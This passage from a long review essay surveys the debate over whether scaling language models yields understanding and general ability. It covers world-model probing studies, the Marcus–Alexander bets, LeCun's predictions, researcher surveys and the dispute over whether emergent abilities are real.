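GPT-3 had not fully learned to add, though. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and 10% on five-digit sums, although the procedure for adding is the same at any length. *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 survey, reports that models are much more accurate at arithmetic with numbers that occur often in text, which should make no difference to a model that has learned the procedure. GPT-3 seems to have been somewhere between memorizing sums and learning the procedure. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but they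 also get post-training and tools, so their scores are weaker evidence of what prediction alone produces.

Branwen concluded that a modest improvement in loss had brought a great deal of ability. Branwen wrote that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to about 1.73 for GPT-3, but the first figure is in bits and the second in natural-logarithm units. In the same units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about a quarter. The gain in ability therefore came with a smaller improvement in loss than Branwen thought, which strengthens the conclusion.

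### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Some critics deny that learning to predict text leads to understanding it. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning the words themselves, cannot learn what they mean. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to convey, which lies outside the text. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and then impersonates one of the correspondents. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with the object.

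In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string together words in likely combinations without reference to meaning. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a worry common to such arguments, that a model might perform well by relying on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the text. Such a model would then fail on unfamiliar material.

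One reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story allows. People write about sticks, bears and weapons in ways that depend on how those things behave, and a model that predicts the writing well has to reproduce much of that structure. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked for sentences that used them. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it produced a sentence with a plausible past tense, "screeghed", which it can't have copied from its training text. Many current models also train on images and sound, so the premise that they learn from form alone doesn't fit them.

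If meaning requires an intention to communicate or contact with the things words refer to, better prediction may never supply it, and no test score would show otherwise. But whether scaling wastes compute depends on what models can do. The octopus argument implies that a text-trained system should fail at practical requests about new situations, yet language models now answer such requests routinely. Transformer observes that predicting as well as today's leading models do takes complex representations of language, which long ago made them more than stochastic parrots.

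A more practical objection is that the scaling laws are correct but don't matter, because perplexity means almost nothing to the people who use a model. On this view, larger models have gained new abilities so far, but if they can only do the kinds of task found in their training text, the gains will stop once there are no new kinds of task to add to that text.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether perplexity is related to other abilities. They measured how well 31 publicly available models from many developers compressed web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that were too recent to be in the training data. They measured compression in bits per character because the models split text into tokens differently. They then compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.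 Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas.

The study makes it hard to call the loss irrelevant, at least for base models and benchmarks of that period, but it does not answer the second half of the objection. It left out models too weak to have the abilities, so it could not show how abilities begin. A line fitted to existing models is no evidence about abilities that none of them has. The study also does not separate the effect of better prediction from the effects of other things that well-funded developers do better.

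### What a predictor has inside

Part of the dispute over surface statistics is about how models make their predictions, and researchers can settle that part for small worlds whose rules they know. Li and colleagues used Othello, a board game in which each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They trained a transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares such as "C4, D3". The training data included no boards or rules, and the model's only task was to predict the next move.

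The model's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with one specific opening move out of the four possible, which was a quarter of all games. On test games that included the missing opening, the error rate was 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. The probes identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. A probe might pick up information that the network holds but never uses, so they also edited the activations to change one disc's color, for example from white to black, and checked how the predicted moves changed.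 The new predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

This is strong evidence that a pure predictor can build a working model of what generated its data. Li and colleagues had needed nonlinear probes to find the board state, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simple linear representation in the same network. It did this by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used both championship and random games and again found evidence of a world model.

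Othello is an easy case, however. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They proved that a model has recovered the whole system if it allows exactly the valid next tokens after every possible sequence, but a model that is nearly always right may have recovered none of it.

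Their example is a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A move is valid unless its column is full, so a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the game, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

They next trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, generated from the real street map of 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of taxi rides. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with random changes to the distances, and one from random wandering. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The first found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. A probe could read the current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases, so by the tests used on Othello, all three had learned the map.

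Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models accepted the same onward directions after two different routes to the same place, when the destination was also the same. Out of a perfect 1.00, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The researchers drew the map implied by the second model's directions, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map drawn from true directions, with errors added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes alone did not explain the false map.

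The faulty map caused errors when the route had to change. Vafa and colleagues replaced some turns with other legal ones, as a road closure would. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of journeys validly with no detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. The model trained on random wandering did almost as well with a 10% chance of a detour as with none, and it still completed 74% of journeys when 75% of turns were detours.

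Both experiments suggest that the training data determined success or failure. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the Othello models, the one trained on random games passed and the one trained on championship games failed. Random games and random walks include unusual situations where a rule of thumb fails, and which expert players and taxi drivers seldom encounter. The amount of data also differed, which makes the comparison less clear, but the altered shortest routes contained 14 times as many tokens as the plain ones and produced a map that was no more coherent. Human writing is purposeful, like championship games, but far more varied.

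For large language models the evidence is also mixed. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about the seating of three people. It solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the test of treating equivalent sets of clues alike. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. This is a real method that covers sums the model has never seen, as we would expect from Branwen's argument. But it differs from the procedure taught in schools, which the model described when asked how it had reached the answer.

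### How much the incentive is worth

The compression argument shows that a predictor has an incentive to learn the process behind its data. The strength of that incentive depends on how often the knowledge helps. If one token in a million depends on adding two long numbers, and learning to add raises the model's probability for the right token from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 2.2 and the average loss by 0.0000022. Ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the average loss by 0.053, about 24,000 times as much.

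Such an ability would not visibly change the loss curve when it appeared, and a model with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by learning other things first. A larger model trained on more text has more capacity and sees the rare case more often, which is a good reason to expect abilities to come with scale. But we can't use this argument to predict when they will appear, and the Manhattan models show that a model can predict nearly as well as possible with a world model that fails when a route includes a detour. Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

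## How did opinion shift around 2022?

Nobody had predicted where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and most researchers took little notice when they did. OpenAI released the paper in May 2020 with no blog post or press campaign. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen described near silence apart from a few dismissive remarks, and doubted that many laboratories would change their plans. The public became interested that summer, once OpenAI let people try the model.

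### Why GPT-3 left people cold

Several companies had the money and machines to copy GPT-3, but 152 days after its release, Branwen found that none had published a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, a tenth of GPT-3's size. Branwen attributed this to a lack of conviction. DeepMind was best known for reinforcement learning programs that mastered Go, StarCraft and Atari games. In Branwen's view, its researchers expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the brain's abilities one at a time, scaling up each method once they had found it. Google Brain, Google's other AI group, preferred work that could soon go into products such as Google Translate. OpenAI had far less money and could not beat DeepMind with the same approach, so it bet on scale.

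This was an outsider's guess about private plans, and it was already becoming outdated. DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher in November and December 2020 but published nothing about it for a year. Some of what looked like a change of mind in 2022 was therefore laboratories disclosing decisions they had made much earlier.

Within days of GPT-3's release, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who used GPT-2 heavily and admired it, published "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". The blogger argued that GPT-2 had been an advance because people did not yet know what a much bigger transformer could do, while GPT-3 only made the same point at a larger scale. GPT-3 still did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. Its scores there rose with the first solved example in the prompt and then hardly moved, a poor sign for a model that was supposed to learn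 from examples. The blogger also asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth example of an addition problem that it had not learned from the forty-ninth. The most interesting result, GPT-3's correct use of invented words, rested on six trials.

One reader replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted more general abilities from scaling the same design, and that GPT-3 had now confirmed this. Another asked what the blogger, nostalgebraist, would have forecast for a 175-billion-parameter model. nostalgebraist answered that existing trends would continue, as they had, and that models trained for a particular task would stay well ahead. The blogger also pointed out that the smooth average curve hid some tasks on which GPT-3's scores had already levelled off and others on which they were too noisy to interpret.

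That was a fair reading of the charts, but the practical judgement has held up less well. The blogger expected a few days of preparing training examples to always beat writing a prompt, whereas most people now tell a general model what they want. By November 2021, in nostalgebraist (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you*, the complaint had become that nearly everyone was either too impressed by the scaling of language models or not impressed enough.

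### Marcus's wall and the spring of 2022

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued against scaling in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He opened with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outdo them within five years. Marcus wrote that machines had not replaced any radiologists by 2022.

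Marcus argued that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He also said they were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. His most testable claim was that research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 already showed that scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed joining neural networks to explicit symbolic rules. His evidence for this approach included the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest in a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

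The evidence on reasoning changed within weeks. In April, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. By the standard of Chinchilla, which DeepMind had published days before, PaLM was much too large for its training text, with about 1.4 tokens per parameter instead of 20. It was still far better than GPT-3 at problems with several steps, partly because of a new method called chain-of-thought prompting. Google researchers had reported in January that a large model does better on such problems when the solved examples in its prompt show the working as well as the answer.

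On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, PaLM's score rose from 18% to 57% when the examples showed the working. That put it slightly ahead of the best earlier system, which OpenAI had trained specially for the task. The trick depended on size. It raised the score of a 62-billion-parameter version from 10% to 30%, and it did nothing for the version with 8 billion, which stayed at 4 or 5%. (Google researchers collected many cases of this kind in June and called them emergent abilities.)

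Part of the apparent limit on reasoning came from how people phrased their questions. Marcus's complaint about truthfulness held up better, because the larger models continued to invent facts.

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It turned everything, including joint movements and button presses, into tokens and learned to predict the next one, mostly from recordings of other agents. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He said the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data.

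Gato itself was poor evidence that scaling would lead to general intelligence. It had 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot. DeepMind also trained two smaller versions, which performed worse, but three models this small are a weak basis for extrapolating that far. Gato did show that next-token prediction can teach a network to act as well as write. A critic could also fairly question whether "smarter memory", an item on de Freitas's list, was a matter of scale.

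Marcus saw no such promise in it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* quotes him saying "this doesn't really work". The piece objects that critics could dismiss systems like Gato only by changing the definition of intelligence, since the same feats had been impossible a few years earlier.

### The forecasts that Minerva broke

Both camps were relying on impressions. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had tried to improve on that in August 2021 by commissioning professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks for each of the next four years.

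One of these was MATH, a set of 12,500 secondary-school competition problems. Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others had published it that March, when the best model answered about 7% correctly. They thought making models larger was an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The forecasters expected a top score of about 13% by the end of June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, three years earlier than forecast.

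Google made Minerva by continuing PaLM's pretraining on scientific papers and on web pages that contain mathematics. It then had the model write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved at each stage.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
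| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

Each column improves with size, but the largest PaLM, with no extra training in mathematics, still fell short of the forecast of 13%. The smallest Minerva scored nearly double that forecast with a sixty-seventh of the parameters. So the forecasters were not far wrong about the effect of scaling up general pretraining, but they underestimated how much a developer could improve a large model with the right text and more computation per question. Minerva still learned from that text by next-token prediction, so it supports the scaling camp's view of the method, but it gives much less support to the idea that only size mattered.

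The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla had done well. They expected a top score of 57%, and the best was about 67%. But they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures designed to fool them, expecting 70% when the best system reached 67%. Marcus had complained for years about this kind of unreliability.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

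A survey from the same weeks shows that most specialists were still far from de Freitas's view. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models belong to, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with whatever compute and data could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents had predicted that 47% would agree, the widest gap between belief and prediction in the survey. They also underestimated doubts about the field's emphasis on scale, guessing that 58% would consider it excessive when 72% did.

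Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models did not reflect what researchers thought. Someone who followed the field through announcements and Twitter in the spring of 2022 could easily have concluded that half of its researchers had come to favor scaling. Many who had doubts may have kept quiet because they thought they were in a minority.

The sample was small and unrepresentative. It covered 327 people, about 5% of those who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these, 73% worked in universities, and 58% worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Academics had reason to resent research they could not afford, and people who complained about scale also tended to complain about the influence of private companies. Industry researchers may have been underrepresented,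 but so were researchers in Asia, and nothing suggests that a representative sample would have raised the 17% to 47%.

The statement was also so strong that a researcher could reject it because of the words "any important" and still expect a great deal from larger models. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. About half thought that some progress would require explicit linguistic structure (50%) or strong assumptions designed by experts (51%). The typical respondent seems to have believed that scaling was producing important progress but would not be enough on its own.

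### Alexander against Marcus

Marcus held a firmer version of that view, and in June 2022 he defended it against Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had published a list of GPT-2's failures in January 2020 and, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, a list of GPT-3's that August. In his post *My Bet*, Alexander reports trying a sample of the same prompts on OpenAI's newest model. It answered five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts correctly, depending on how strict the marking was, and scored 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. One prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half, while the newer model's was to take the legs off the table.

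Alexander tried a similar prompt of his own alongside each of Marcus's examples, in case OpenAI had trained the model on them. He argued that bigger models kept fixing the failures that Marcus offered as evidence of a permanent limitation, usually within a year or two. He did not claim to have proved that language models could become intelligent.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that right answers had become more likely but saw "zero qualitative change". Davis found that Alexander had retried only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not see any that the newer one had begun to get wrong. The flaw matters because these models choose words partly at random, so a model that answers each question correctly half the time will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second attempt without having improved. When Davis ran the full set of questions,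 he found a much smaller gain and some questions on which the newer model did worse.

The original lists had weaknesses too. OpenAI had promised Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3 but never gave it, so they tried about 150 prompts through someone else's account. nostalgebraist, who did not much admire the GPT-3 paper, thought several of the continuations Marcus and Davis marked as mistakes were good ways to carry on an odd story.

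Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day if OpenAI gave them access. Alexander declined because he expected the same. His Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* asks why the improvement should stop short of human level. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 had about a hundred billion and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander's rough figure for the brain, which he called "irresponsible", was 100 trillion. Improvement between two models so much smaller than the brain could not show that progress would level off. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and took this as a hint that common sense comes in degrees.

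Alexander then gave probabilities, and Marcus replied with his own in Marcus, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*.

| Claim | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, as Marcus himself will admit | 97% | Agreed |
| By 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague |
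| AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague |
| It will also do without deliberately added symbolic machinery | 66% | 20% |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

Marcus accepted the last two as bets. The two men agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought it more likely than not that AGI would take at least one more paradigm shift, and they differed mainly on whether that shift would involve symbols.

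Marcus and Alexander had also not settled what would count as a shift. Marcus would count any system that used a language model as one component of a larger design, such as one with a separate memory it could read and write. Alexander considered it a minor addition to give a model longer inputs, sensors and the ability to act. A system with all of these would let both of them claim to have been right. Marcus was more definite about what would change his mind. He promised to post a video admitting his mistake if a "GPT-10" that was only a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

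### The bet on pictures

Alexander made one bet with terms clear enough to settle, but it was with a reader called Vitor, not Marcus. It concerned compositionality, the ability to put the parts of a description together in the right relations. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but if asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it was likely to put it on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would take something close to general intelligence. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of the problem.

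They chose five descriptions. One called for a library scene in stained glass, where a raven carrying a key sits on a woman's shoulder, and another for a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one picture was right in every detail.

Three months after making the bet, Scott Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had met the terms with its pictures of the cat, the llama and the farmer. Imagen did not generate pictures of people, so robots replaced them. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Most accepted the cat. They split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought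 the robot looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral. When other raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the same prompts, they preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five. Alexander withdrew his claim that he had won the bet.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts the rest of the bet. In January 2024 Surge's chief gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, though users of prediction markets had put the chance of a win by then at 62%, and the forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%. In late 2024 Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three, while a reader gave it four in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, and Branwen, whom the two bettors had named as judge, ruled for Alexander.

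Alexander's three-year prediction was right, but his claim of success after three months was wrong. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from scale. Google reported in 2022 that enlarging the language model inside Imagen improved its pictures much more than enlarging the part that draws them, which fits Alexander's original guess. But OpenAI also changed the method between DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. The newer system generates the image within the language model itself, and no one tested a larger DALL-E with the old design.

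In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that it showed much, because the five prompts had been public for three years and developers could have trained on them or similar ones. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a stage with five characters, including a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a crowded picture of a fox that GPT-4o could not get right, and he compared its difficulty to that of a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once. Marcus offered a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

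### LeCun's table, and ChatGPT

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a bolder prediction than any of Marcus's. He believed that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because this is too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and soon anyone could try LeCun's example on a text-only model. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, answered that the object would move with the table. Its training text mostly ended in 2021, before LeCun gave the example, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from him. The newer model in Alexander's test was also trained only on text, and it answered correctly that a wide table goes through a doorway once its legs are off.

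LeCun was probably right that almost nobody writes the rule down, but he wrongly assumed that models can learn from text only what it states. As with the sticks in the octopus story, people constantly write things that depend on the rule, about trays of glasses, cups on dashboards and luggage on carts.

LeCun has kept his broader position. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he argued that models which produce one token after another will not lead to superhuman intelligence, because they understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan only in a primitive way, if at all. A right answer about a table does not refute this, since a model with a shallow grasp of the subject could give it. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports another of his arguments, based on the amount of data. A four-year-old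 has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte a second, so the child has taken in something like 10^14 bytes through sight. That is far more data than the text a language model trains on, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never reach human level.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts raw signal, and most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before. People blind from birth learn how objects behave through touch and hearing. The new argument is also much harder to test than the old one, because it includes no specific prediction about what a text-trained model will be unable to do. In a June 2022 paper, LeCun set out a different design, built around a world model.

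ChatGPT shifted opinion more than any advance in its pretraining would explain. Earlier in 2022, OpenAI had shown that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with post-training to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI applied similar post-training to a newer large model and released it as a free chat website, which gained a million users within five days. Most of them were seeing the results of two years of scaling for the first time.

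### Expectations moved, and the argument about AGI did not

The best measure of the change comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey. The 2022 survey ran from June to August, after PaLM and Gato, so those two results had barely changed the average researcher's forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 (March 2023) between that survey and the next. Hinton said in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

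Investment shifted too. In 2020, Branwen asked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* whether GPT-3 would start an arms race to build models a hundred times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, at the centre of reinforcement learning agents. A note beside the question, dated October 2025, reads "Roughly, yes."

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus now describes his 2022 essay as an argument about why scaling would not bring AGI. The essay did argue that, and nothing in 2022 refuted it. But it also suggested that larger models might already be close to diminishing returns in reasoning and common sense, and results from PaLM, Minerva and GPT-4 contradicted that. No improvement short of AGI can disprove the remaining claim. The scaling camp has a similar problem, since no failure can disprove its claim while a larger model can still be built.

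In Patel's late 2023 dialogue on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the Skeptic no longer says that larger models will fail to improve on ordinary tests. He says those tests reward memorization, and points to SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs on which GPT-4 scored 1.7%. (In 2025 the leading models scored above 70% on a checked subset of it.) Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right about language models and similar systems.

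## Are the sudden jumps in ability real?

Some of the optimism about scaling in 2022 rested on abilities that appeared in larger models after smaller ones had shown no sign of them. If scaling produces abilities this suddenly, a laboratory can hope that its next model will do something current test scores don't predict. There is much less reason for that hope if the apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests.

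### Scores that left chance level abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a chart of scores against training compute, the line stays at chance level over a wide range and then climbs well above it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases from published results, including these:

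| Test | Models | Smallest model clearly above chance | Its training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| The same test | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 10^23 FLOP |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Word in Context, whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

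GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark. Brown and colleagues suspected its design, in which the model reads only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance once it was large enough, which contradicted their explanation. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which took about as much compute as GPT-3, still scored no better than chance.

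### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the models improve smoothly and that all-or-nothing scoring makes the gains look like sudden jumps.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

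| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct tokens less than doubles, while the success rate on whole answers rises about 600-fold. Small tests make the jump look more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 90% chance of getting none right, which a chart would show as zero.

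Multiple-choice tests hide progress in a different way. A question is usually scored as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability. If a model raises the right option's probability from 10% to 30% but gives a wrong option 35%, it gets no credit. A slight further increase then gets it full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Scoring the same outputs by how many token additions, deletions or changes would correct them showed gradual improvement instead. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance on whole answers.

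*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reports that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench came from just two scores, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score. Both scores are common, so that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all BIG-Bench results used them. The paper also includes a more direct check using Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where their multiple-choice score had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

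Their last experiment deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed limit, larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. The same happened with networks that recognised handwritten characters when a network scored only if it got several in a row right.

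This proves that the way a test is scored can create a jump, and the GPT-3 results show that it did so for arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also acknowledged that errors on successive tokens are not independent, although the simple formula matched the shape of the published curves.

### Jumps that matter to users

The same table can also support the view that the jumps are real for someone who needs the whole answer to be correct. A telephone number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and a program with one wrong token may not run. By that standard, the model goes from nearly always failing to succeeding more than half the time.

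The effect grows with the length of the task. On a 1,000-token answer, a model that gets each token right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each token right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. Their loss differs by only 0.009 per token. So even if each increase in scale lowers the loss by less, as Marcus points out, the smaller drop may still be worth the compute. This arithmetic exaggerates the effect, because many long answers have more than one acceptable wording and a model can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, but small gains in per-token accuracy still matter more on longer tasks.

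The word "emergent" mixes three separate questions. The first is whether the underlying quantity, such as the probability of the right token, rises smoothly with scale. The second is whether the answers suddenly become more useful, which may happen even if the underlying quantity rises smoothly. The third is whether researchers can forecast which ability will arrive at what scale. Schaeffer and colleagues addressed the first question, and their evidence is strong for arithmetic but incomplete elsewhere.

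### Cases that survive smooth scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved during training on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

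Du and colleagues replaced the usual score on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to the level a model reaches by giving all four options the same probability. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually, so smooth scoring showed a late start but no sudden jump.

The threshold depended on loss rather than size. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, so a small model trained on more text could acquire the ability too. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" had already noted 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, nearly three times as large, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The compute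 at which an ability first appeared may therefore be more than it needs, which matters for the complaint that developers could get the same abilities with less.

Sharper jumps appear within single training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next.

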